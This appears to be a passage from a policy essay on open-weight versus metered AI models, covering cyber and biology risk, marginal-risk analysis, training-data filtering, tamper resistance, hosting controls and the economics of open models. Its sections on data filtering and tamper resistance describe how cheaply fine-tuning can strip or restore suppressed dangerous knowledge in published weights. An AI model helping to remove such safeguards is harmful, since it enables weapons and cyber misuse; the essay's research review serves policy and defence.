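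The agency's findings support the view that preparation works, because defences that organisations already know about would have stopped most of these attacks. But many of the victims could have adopted those defences years earlier, so a few more months might not have made much difference to them. The resold access also shows that a metered model gives defenders a head start only over attackers who can't use someone else's account.

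### Defenders outside the chosen circle

Metering also keeps tools from defenders. Anthropic concedes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work, and that defenders need the most powerful tools. Approval for the program's lowest tier helps with only some tasks. The Hacker News reports that on CyScenarioBench, a set of 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task for a user without approval, 46 for a user approved for defensive work and none for a user approved for offensive testing. If most of those tasks resemble attacks, the lowest tier is working as Anthropic intends. But a small team that needs to test its own system by attacking it still has to qualify for the higher tier.

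Z.ai made this objection when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that advanced defensive tools should reach small security teams and open-source developers instead of remaining under the control of a few closed-model companies, as Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported. Some evidence supports it. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

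How much a defender loses by being excluded depends on whose software it uses. A small firm that runs Firefox benefits when Mozilla uses Mythos to fix the browser, and only has to install the update. The firm gets no such help with software it wrote itself or with a badly configured server. While the restriction holds, most of its attackers lack the model too, so the firm is no worse off than before. Its problem begins when an open-weight model arrives, because it has to start fixing flaws just as attackers start looking for them.

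Choosing partners whose code many others use therefore makes sense, but it can't replace widening access before downloadable models catch up. Anthropic expanded its verification programme in October, after the release of GLM-5.3. Security teams that gained access only then had been shut out for the whole head start that the restriction was supposed to provide.

### Biology

The case for delay is much weaker if the danger is a model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, because human bodies can't be updated every week as software can. If society would take ten years to remove half of its vulnerability to new diseases, then by the formula above, a six-month delay would leave 97% of that vulnerability in place.

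A delay that only postpones a danger still has some value. If the spread of the ability created a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack every year, delaying that spread by six months would avoid about half a percentage point of risk in total. A protective measure that halved the yearly chance would avoid that much risk every year. Delay is a poor substitute for such measures, but it helps if they would otherwise come too late.

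Some measures don't require anyone to become immune. An attacker needs materials as well as instructions, so companies that make DNA to order can check customers and refuse dangerous sequences. Toner, who isn't a biosecurity expert and offers her list as a sketch, also suggests monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, developing broad antiviral drugs and building the capacity to make vaccines quickly. Most of these measures need factories, laboratories or public budgets and take years, so an early forecast can help more than a few months of restricted access. In 2025, Toner thought models were close enough to helping novices create known pathogens that this work should begin at once.

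The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that when models run on local hardware, nobody can detect their misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or enforce guardrails. This is somewhat overstated, because investigators can still notice purchases and laboratory work. But the concern will apply to more people as models shrink. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. A delay of some months is therefore worth less in biology than in cybersecurity, while a mistake about who gets access could do far more harm.

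### Marginal risk

All of this concerns the harm that an open release adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this marginal risk. A test in which a model describes how to grow a virus provides little evidence of marginal risk if a textbook gives the same description.

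Kapoor and colleagues propose that researchers identify a specific threat, establish how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope, and then look for evidence of the risk that the open model adds. Researchers should also ask how easily society could defend against this added risk, and state their assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues assessed earlier research on misuse this way, including research on cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found that it was insufficient to establish the added risk. Epoch's Firefox experiment partly meets their standard for one threat, because it shows that a published model can do, for about $1,000, work that used to require rare skills or access to a restricted model. It doesn't measure how many attackers would take advantage of that.

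Under the framework, the purpose of a delay is to give defenders time to repair the relevant flaws before an open-weight model arrives. For a given arrival date, the model's marginal risk is low if they have repaired most of those flaws and higher if they have repaired few.

Critics reply that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose that each of five successive releases raises an attacker's chance of success by a fifth. Each looks like a modest addition to the one before, but together they multiply the attacker's chance by about 2.5, even though no developer published a model that looked unacceptable. Closed developers can use the same reasoning, as Anthropic did when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's filters.

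Researchers could instead compare every release with the tools available at a fixed point, such as the month before Mythos Preview. That would show the cumulative increase, but would blame the latest developer for abilities that people already had. Comparing a release with current tools is right for deciding whether withholding one more model would help, while using a fixed point is better for deciding whether the whole series of releases has gone too far. If governments compare releases only with current tools, the first developer to publish a dangerous ability bears nearly all of the blame, and every later developer can correctly say that its own model adds very little.

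## Whether limits can be attached to open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all four of an operator's powers, but it still chooses what the model knows, how hard the model is to change, how large it is and when it comes out. Each of these choices can limit misuse to some degree, but most of them affect every user alike. For example, keeping virology knowledge out of a model so that it can't help terrorists also prevents it from helping vaccine researchers with virology.

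### Leaving knowledge out of training

Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens leaves the information in its weights, so a little fine-tuning can bring the answers back. Developers can instead remove the relevant text from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their stricter filter discarded the documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, which made up about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small language model to restore some of the harmless documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

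The researchers tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On the harder of two question formats, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing, and their general abilities did not suffer. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology through fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (each a small adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of text. Models with safeguards added after training resisted for less than a tenth as long.

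The filtered models could still use a relevant passage if the researchers supplied it with the question. A search tool can therefore restore much of what the filter removed, although someone with such a tool could also read the passage without the model's help.

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is also cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computing cost at less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the greater obstacle. The harmless test questions and texts they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to assemble. In Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment, filtering gave little protection once the data were available. They trained models of proteins, rather than language, without any viral proteins. Filtering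 hurt the largest models most, but restoring the lost performance took only about $80 of computing.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data worked better on larger models. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing single tokens with removing whole documents. When they removed tokens, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, it was about as good as one trained with a thirtieth of the computing. But the largest open-weight models are hundreds of times bigger, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether such models need more thorough filtering because they learn more from whatever the filter misses.

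*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the original result. It found that the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model's advantage could disappear after a change to how its weights are represented, one that takes little compute and leaves its answers the same. A model that lacks knowledge therefore won't necessarily be slow to relearn it. The runs lasted about 300 steps, so they don't show how the models would compare over 10,000.

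Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works best for whole fields of science or engineering and poorly for narrow topics or for tendencies such as rudeness. One attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Hacking is particularly hard to filter because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps with the knowledge needed to defend it. Filtering is therefore least promising in cybersecurity and most promising in biology, where a delay of some months achieves least.

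*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related training method that gathers unwanted knowledge in a dedicated part of the model, which the developer can then delete. The developer might be able to publish the reduced model and offer the complete one to vetted users through a metered service. Researchers have so far tested the method only on small models.

### Training models to resist change

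Developers can also train a model so that what they suppressed is harder to restore through later fine-tuning. The inventors of such methods often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best methods fail after several hundred fine-tuning steps in other researchers' tests. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

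In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, even fine-tuning the model on unrelated encyclopedia text undid one of the strongest methods of this kind. A company adapting a model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. The method still complemented filtering, because it made the model worse at using dangerous passages supplied with a question. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

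The strongest recent evidence that limits can be attached to open weights comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which suppressed medical knowledge throughout the main training as well as filtering the data. Restoring a one-billion-parameter model to the level of an unfiltered one then took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $100 estimate above, the cost would rise to about $2,000, which would deter a curious amateur but not a criminal group.

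Claims like these are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to provide a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models, using nine kinds of attack. Model developers rarely publish such results before a release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

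Even if safeguards become much more expensive to remove, fine-tuning has to succeed only once, because whoever removes them can publish the altered weights for everyone else. Metering does not have this limitation, since an operator's checks get in the way of every person who wants to misuse a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that skilled teams can pass altered models to ordinary users in this way. The framework, by Z.ai and the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends that developers judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-equipped team could make from it.

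### Size and hosting companies

Many people who can download a very large model don't have enough memory to run it. The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Two trillion parameters at 4 bits each need one terabyte, and the computer needs additional memory for the text it is processing.

| Parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits each | Hardware that could hold them |
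|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 1,000 GB | A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips (1,128 GB) |
| 400 billion | 200 GB | Two H200 chips, or a workstation with unusually large memory |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | One good consumer graphics card |

Few people own an eight-chip server, but renting one costs $40 an hour at the price Maiwald and colleagues assume, $5 per chip per hour. Criminals can therefore still use a model that needs such a server, but they would generally have to rent it from a company that could check who they are. Tse and colleagues regard hosting companies and the sites that distribute models as the main remaining points of control after a model is published.

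A hosting company that runs the model itself and charges for answers can screen requests much as Anthropic does. One that rents out bare machines knows who is paying and how heavily they use the chips, but usually not which model they are running or why. A would-be attacker will prefer to rent bare machines, or to use a company in a country that requires no checks. Unless most large hosts apply similar rules, those with stricter checks will mainly lose business.

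Hugging Face hosts more than two million public models, and Casper and colleagues say that platforms like it struggle to find models that break their rules. When users upload altered versions of a model, the restrictions in its original licence are often missing.

Hosts' control also weakens as models shrink. Epoch AI found that models for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year, which suggests how long that control lasts. If the first open-weight model with a given ability arrives six months after the frontier model and needs a large server, hosts remain a bottleneck for roughly six more months. For some abilities the period may be shorter. GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models in Epoch's cyber comparison, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts its minimum memory at 217 GB. That is about a fifth of the terabyte calculated above, though the figure is probably for a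 compressed version, which may perform somewhat worse.

### Publishing the weights later

A developer can offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights after testing. Until then, it can correct the model or decide not to publish it. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, and again in July 2025, when it delayed gpt-oss for further safety tests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to find out how dangerous it could become. OpenAI decided that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and published it. Hundreds of versions without safeguards followed. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

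Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the most relevant recent case. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights until 28 August because the model's ability to find security flaws had grown more than planned. At first, only trusted partners could use it, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety as its public reason for such a delay.

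Two weeks is enough to test the model and fix some of its faults, but not to repair much of the world's software. If defenders fix half of their remaining flaws every six months, about 95% would remain after two weeks. Z.ai had also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to refuse malicious tasks, but people who run the weights themselves can remove these protections. GLM-5.3 scored 54% at writing exploits on ExploitBench, up from 24% for its predecessor, according to Z.ai's own figures in KIberblick.

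A delay is therefore most useful if the tests can lead to a decision not to publish. Tse and colleagues' framework, which appeared three months later, sorts models into a green zone for full publication, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release and a red zone in which the developer suspends release. The limits are stricter for open-weight models than for hosted ones because the developer can't rely on monitoring. But each developer applies these limits to its own models, and a competitor with laxer limits can still publish.

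Technical options between a hosted service and a full download exist mostly in research. A developer could publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could run the model without connecting to them. This would slow the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part of a large model. Another option is to encrypt the model so that users need the developer's help for each query, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

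### The case for a middle path

Özcan and colleagues combine several of these limits into a policy in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They argue that developers should open a model in proportion to the evidence that doing so is safe, and that ideology, habit and commercial pressure are poor reasons for publishing. They want independent testing institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to develop the standards, while governments strengthen society's defences.

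Under a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, most models would remain free to download. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download its weights, much as some medical databases restrict access to patient records. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. The think tank accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

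This is a sensible way to decide about one model, and it would preserve many benefits of openness for the large majority of models that pose little risk. Its weakest part is the restricted download, which failed to contain Meta's first Llama model. Unlike a leaked medical record, which harms the patient it describes, a leaked model gives everyone the ability that the restriction was meant to contain. The sandbox avoids this problem because the developer keeps the weights, but that makes it a form of metered access. For the most dangerous models, the middle path is therefore close to keeping the weights closed. It also needs common thresholds, because holding back a model achieves little if other developers publish an equivalent one.

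### Displacement, and rules built into chips

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) objects that restricting open models may move the danger instead of reducing it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, notes that the United States has about three quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips, and China about 15%. Most countries can't train a leading model, so downloading one is among their few ways to have AI that they control. If governments block downloads and offer no supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to use unofficial channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then know less about how people use AI.

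The evidence for this comes mainly from neighbouring fields. American prosecutors uncovered a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. American export restrictions on strong encryption failed in the 1990s because people could copy the code. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels the benefit. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce risks, particularly from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may offset the gain.

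The argument also applies better to a restriction that drives people off a monitored service than to a limit on publishing weights. Regulators already can't see what someone does with a downloaded model at home, so they lose little visibility by stopping the download. The June directive, which cut foreigners off from Fable 5, is therefore closer to what Gomes describes.

Gomes proposes to leave models open and put the safeguards in the chips that run them. A secure processor inside each chip would enforce rules and prove to outsiders that it was doing so. There would be three rules to begin with:

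- Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only on verified installations, which would prevent unauthorised copying.
- Chips would report regularly that they were following the rules, and lose some of their abilities if they stopped.

The first rule would miss the alteration that matters most here, which is removing a model's safeguards. Gomes points out that this takes very little computing, so it would fall far below any threshold meant for large training runs. The second rule would be more effective, but a model that runs only on approved machines is no longer open-weight in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues say the same about locking models to hardware in general, and expect it to be useful only in niche cases. The rule would also need a way to stop people from running an ordinary copy of the weights on an ordinary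 chip.

Such chips would also take years to spread, and existing ones will keep working. Most current systems for protected computing rely on general-purpose processors, which in one set of tests ran models about 12 times more slowly than graphics chips. Gomes compares the transition to the phasing out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, when governments restricted new production first and tolerated old equipment for a while. But old refrigerators wear out, whereas people can keep copying published weights and compressing them to fit older chips.

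The political objection may be harder to overcome. A government that can slow down or switch off chips remotely could use that power against critics or foreign competitors, so even allied countries might refuse to buy the chips. Gomes would require several parties to approve each such action, record it in a log open to independent audit, and make the rules expire unless the parties renew them. These protections would make abuse harder, but they depend on governments sharing control of chips that they currently use as a bargaining tool.

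## Why users choose open models, and whether closed ones can still pay for themselves

Most people who download an open-weight model choose it because it is cheap, because they can alter it, or because nobody can later cut them off. They have no interest in removing its safeguards. Closed developers can compete on price and let customers adapt hosted models in limited ways. But they can't promise that access will last, because a government can order them to withdraw it, as the United States ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026.

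### What the lower price buys

Developers usually charge by the token, and they charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. In February 2026, OpenAI charged $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2, about 33 times what DeepSeek charged for V3.2-Exp, according to *Why China’s Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*. DeepSeek's model was weaker, though, so the ratio overstates the saving on equivalent work.

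Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. On Amazon's cloud, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien had both models turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. The job cost $1.04 with Opus and between $0.21 and $0.35 with Ergo. Ergo wrote 23% more tokens than Opus and produced 20 verified links, compared with 32 from Opus.

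Amazon found a larger saving on its own coding tasks. Ergo cost $1.41 per task on average, a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5 according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The scores below, which Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, are the percentage of tasks each model completed on the first attempt.

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
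|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's coding tasks (private) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Amazon's very long tasks (private) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE, coding (public) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

The open models match the closed ones on DeepSWE but fall far behind on long tasks and science. Amazon has an interest in making Ergo look good, so the results unfavorable to Ergo are more convincing. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports an outside ranking of models on agent tasks in which Ergo is fourth among open models and 32nd overall.

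A cheap model that fails more often can cost more overall, because someone has to find and fix each failure. By Amazon's figures, Opus 5.5 costs about $12.70 more per task than Ergo and fails on about 20 fewer of every 100 tasks. Opus is therefore cheaper overall if a failure costs the customer more than about $64. Fixing broken software could easily take that much in engineer's time, whereas a clumsy summary of a support call costs almost nothing. This is a reason to expect many firms to use both kinds of model.

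Prices per token can also mislead because some models use more tokens than others for the same job. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3's benchmark scores all come from its maximum effort setting, where it typically uses many more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests.

### Chinese models inside American companies

On 20 November 2026 John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of the US House of Representatives' China and Homeland Security committees, published an investigation of American firms that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They attribute this use to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier.

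IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what the lawmakers found when they examined three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot.

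Three companies are too few to show how common this is. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the report's finding that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the comparison the committees used, behind six Chinese ones, though this was before Ergo came out. By August, people had downloaded Qwen models nearly a billion times, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

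Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a single copy can serve millions of people and an automated system can download the same file every night. Spending is no better a measure, because some companies, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, use Chinese models without paying the developers, and that use doesn't appear in anyone's sales figures.

Token counts are more informative. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. OpenAI's volume may have grown by August, but open models clearly do a large share of the work.

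Closed developers have nevertheless kept growing. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning its current rate of sales extended over a year, at more than $65 billion in August. Nearly all of that growth came after May 2025, when Anthropic put its programming tool Claude Code on general sale. Open models were catching up quickly during the same period, yet customers still paid several times as much for Claude. Customers also use open models for some work that they wouldn't pay Claude's prices for. A company that summarises 250,000 calls a day at a fraction of a cent each might stop if the price rose tenfold.

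### Freedom to alter a model

Customers who can alter a model can build a product on it. Anysphere trained Moonshot's base model further and sold the result under its own name. The model's origin became public only when an independent developer identified it. Anysphere's product, Cursor, competes with Claude Code, so having its own model probably also reduces what Anysphere pays a rival.

Airbnb's case shows a second advantage, control over data. The committee chairs accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A downloaded model also stays the same until its user changes it, whereas the operator of a hosted model can update or retire it.

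Licences limit some of this freedom. Anyone may run, alter and redistribute Ergo for free if they follow Amazon's acceptable-use rules. But a company that offers Ergo to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months. The House chairs report that newer Chinese licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate. These terms mostly affect rival cloud companies and don't affect, for example, a bank that runs the model for its own staff.

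Customisation is also worth less when the best closed model is far ahead. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert predicts that nearly every business could eventually build specialised agents with open models, but slowly, and only if closed models don't get so far ahead that customising an open one becomes pointless. Customising could become pointless for work like Amazon's very long tasks. If a company used its own data to raise Ergo's score on those tasks from 20% to 40%, it would still do better with an unmodified Opus 5.5.

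### Whether free models discourage investment

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started an argument about who will pay for frontier models if good substitutes are free. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote in a post of 17 July that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because in the end they "deter further AI capex" (capital expenditure, mainly on data centres and chips). His objection was mainly economic, since he thought that models as capable as K3 made the world only slightly more dangerous.

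The post barely explains how this would happen, but Lambert does. A good free model forces closed developers to charge less, which leaves them less profit to spend on the next model. Investors also expect lower long-run profits, so they value the companies less and invest less in them. Lambert agrees with Ball that this would slow the development of the most advanced AI, but thinks it would be good for society, because people would have more time to solve new problems and power would be less concentrated in a few companies. Lambert doesn't expect the effect to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

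Ball also predicted that if open models came to dominate, the state would probably end up paying for AI as public infrastructure, which Ball called "full AI communism". As evidence, Ball recalled that supporters of open models had lobbied the government for a data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups would train models at public expense and give them away.

Stout (2026) replied a week later in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, on the blog of the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research organisation. Stout argues that a product can become cheap and interchangeable without the state having to supply it. Private companies and volunteers already provide open-source software. Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does, became the basis of Android phones and much of cloud computing, and companies made their money from the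 services around it. Stout adds that free models pose little threat if customers keep paying for frontier ones, and that if customers stop, the better models weren't worth the extra cost to them. Stout concludes that Ball can't claim both that the frontier remains valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment needed to reach it.

Ball can consistently claim both. A new drug may be worth billions to patients, but its inventor will struggle to recover the cost of research if competitors can sell copies a month later. Patents exist partly for this reason. Closed developers instead have the time it takes open models to catch up, which works like a very short patent.

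The length of that lag therefore matters commercially as well as for safety. Anthropic's revenue in August was about $5.4 billion a month. Suppose half of this is left after the cost of serving customers, and customers pay only while Anthropic is ahead. A six-month lead would then bring in about $16 billion for training new models, and a three-month lead about $8 billion. If Anthropic spent the first two months of a six-month lead restricting the model to vetted defenders, as it did with Mythos Preview, and earned little from them, it would have about $11 billion. In practice, customers don't all leave on the day an open model catches up, but a short lag still makes restriction more expensive for the developer and gives defenders less time.

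The Linux comparison is better evidence that companies will fund open models than that they will fund the best ones. Amazon can afford to give Ergo away because it hopes to host the model for customers on its own chips. Nvidia is expanding its open Nemotron models because it expects them to increase demand for its hardware, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). So far, though, the companies that fund models this way have trailed the frontier. Ergo, for example, reached Fable 5's level almost six months later.

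Everyone in this argument has something at stake. Ball's employer earns its money mainly from closed models. The International Center for Law & Economics sells no models but generally opposes heavy regulation of technology companies. Lambert advocates open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter published a day after Stout's reply, also compares open weights to open-source software. Microsoft sells cloud computing, so it can profit from hosting other companies' free models.

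Chinese developers' motives matter too, since their models put most of the pressure on prices. Ball suggests that they publish weights partly because they lack the computing power to serve customers themselves. Consistent with this, Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after K3's debut because demand had exceeded its capacity. The House chairs instead emphasise strategy, saying that state money lets Chinese developers sustain heavy losses while customers abroad become dependent.

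If that is the aim, Stout considers it flawed, because a company that sells below cost to ruin its competitors must eventually raise prices to recover its losses, and it can't raise the price of a file people already have. This is true of published models, but the developer can charge for the next one or keep it closed. The licences that require large users to negotiate are a first step in that direction.

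For events to support Ball, closed developers would have to cut prices sharply on each kind of work soon after an open model could do it, and then reduce their training budgets or fail to raise money because of the lost income. A slowdown alone would prove little, since Anthropic delayed training its next model in November for security and alignment reasons. Stout would be right if prices fell for routine work while spending on frontier training kept rising, or if a company that gives its models away took the lead.

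Anthropic's revenue supports Stout so far, but revenue isn't profit, and the strongest open models were only weeks old when Cloutier and colleagues published the figure. Open models may also take business from other open developers first. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that the spread of Chinese models among American firms is displacing American developers of open models.

### Protection against being cut off

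The June cut-off gave foreign customers a reason other than price to prefer open models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any company in any country could download. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, treats all three announcements as responses to the American decision.

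Governments drew a similar lesson. RUSI links the cut-off to a growing demand for "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the AI it depends on. It describes a European Technological Sovereignty Package with an open-source software strategy and a proposed law to expand Europe's computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

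Partners that want to keep buying American technology also reacted. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, described his country's goal as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners" in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). American executives worried that the order would undermine a government programme to sell American AI abroad, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

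Open weights protect against a sudden cut-off, but they don't guarantee a supply of new models. Mozilla calculates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a country that stopped receiving better models would have tools a year later that could handle tasks less than a quarter as long as those the best closed models could handle.

China could stop the supply too. In October 2026 it published draft export controls that might cover its AI models. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights and considers what this would mean for countries that want AI sovereignty. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the Straits Times columnist Catherine Thorbecke says she thinks Beijing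 isn't stopping the outflow now but is making clear that it can. Governments that build on Qwen to avoid depending on Washington may therefore end up depending on Beijing instead, though less heavily, since they keep the models they have already downloaded.

Dependence can also come from the other technology a model needs to run. A September article in Lawfare compares China's open models to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies once sold to developing countries. The weights are nearly free but useless without that wider technology, which China can also supply. Ethiopia had relied on one Chinese supplier for its network. It took years to regain some bargaining power, and needed a second Chinese supplier to do so.

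DoorDash told House investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could replace Chinese models in most other uses almost immediately. A company with several suppliers and its own engineers is in a better position to switch than a government that has trained a national model on Qwen.

### Did restriction drive users to open models?

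Gomes expects restrictions to push people towards unofficial channels and other suppliers. CSIS, another Washington think tank, had warned in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that an earlier American plan to ration AI exports by country might lead those with limited access to turn to open-source AI as an "escape hatch". The June cut-off seems to support this prediction, but much of the shift to open models had begun earlier.

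The use of Chinese open-weight models and the demand for AI sovereignty both predate the order issued in June, so neither can have begun as a response to it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, December 2025) described widespread adoption of these models around the world. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February 2026. In April, the House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, and CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) warned of rising demands for sovereignty abroad.

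Some of what followed the cut-off must have started before it. A model like GLM-5.2 takes a long time to train, so the cut-off can explain at most when Z.ai released it and how it advertised it. The same is true of Rio's model. The European package includes a proposed law, which the Commission would normally need months to prepare. RUSI's other main example, Singapore's national programme, was already building on Qwen that summer, when RUSI wrote about it.

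The cut-off probably had little immediate effect on users, because few could have built anything on Fable 5 in its three days on sale and the suspension lasted less than three weeks. It mainly changed how much foreign customers trusted that they would keep access to American models. That is more likely to affect contracts and public budgets over several years than downloads in the following weeks.

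Any effect of the order on usage is hard to isolate because GLM-5.2 came out in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August, and each gave people a reason to switch even if they had never heard of the order. Comparing American customers with foreign ones would help, because both groups had access to the new models and lost Fable 5, but the order was aimed only at foreigners. If foreign use of open models rose much faster after June than American use, fear of another cut-off would be a likely cause. Nobody has published such a comparison.

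On current evidence, price and the freedom to alter models explain most of the demand for open models, and nearly all of it among American firms. Restricting frontier models strengthened a preference that many foreign governments already had. It also encouraged some of them to develop their own models, which they might not publish. For example, a British sovereign model could be as closed as Claude, with a British operator deciding who may use it.

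## When making a model available counts as an export

Export controls require a company to get its government's permission before it passes certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. They work best for things that cross a border once, like a machine tool or a set of blueprints. A developer can make an AI model available to foreigners in three ways, only one of which closely resembles this kind of one-time transfer.

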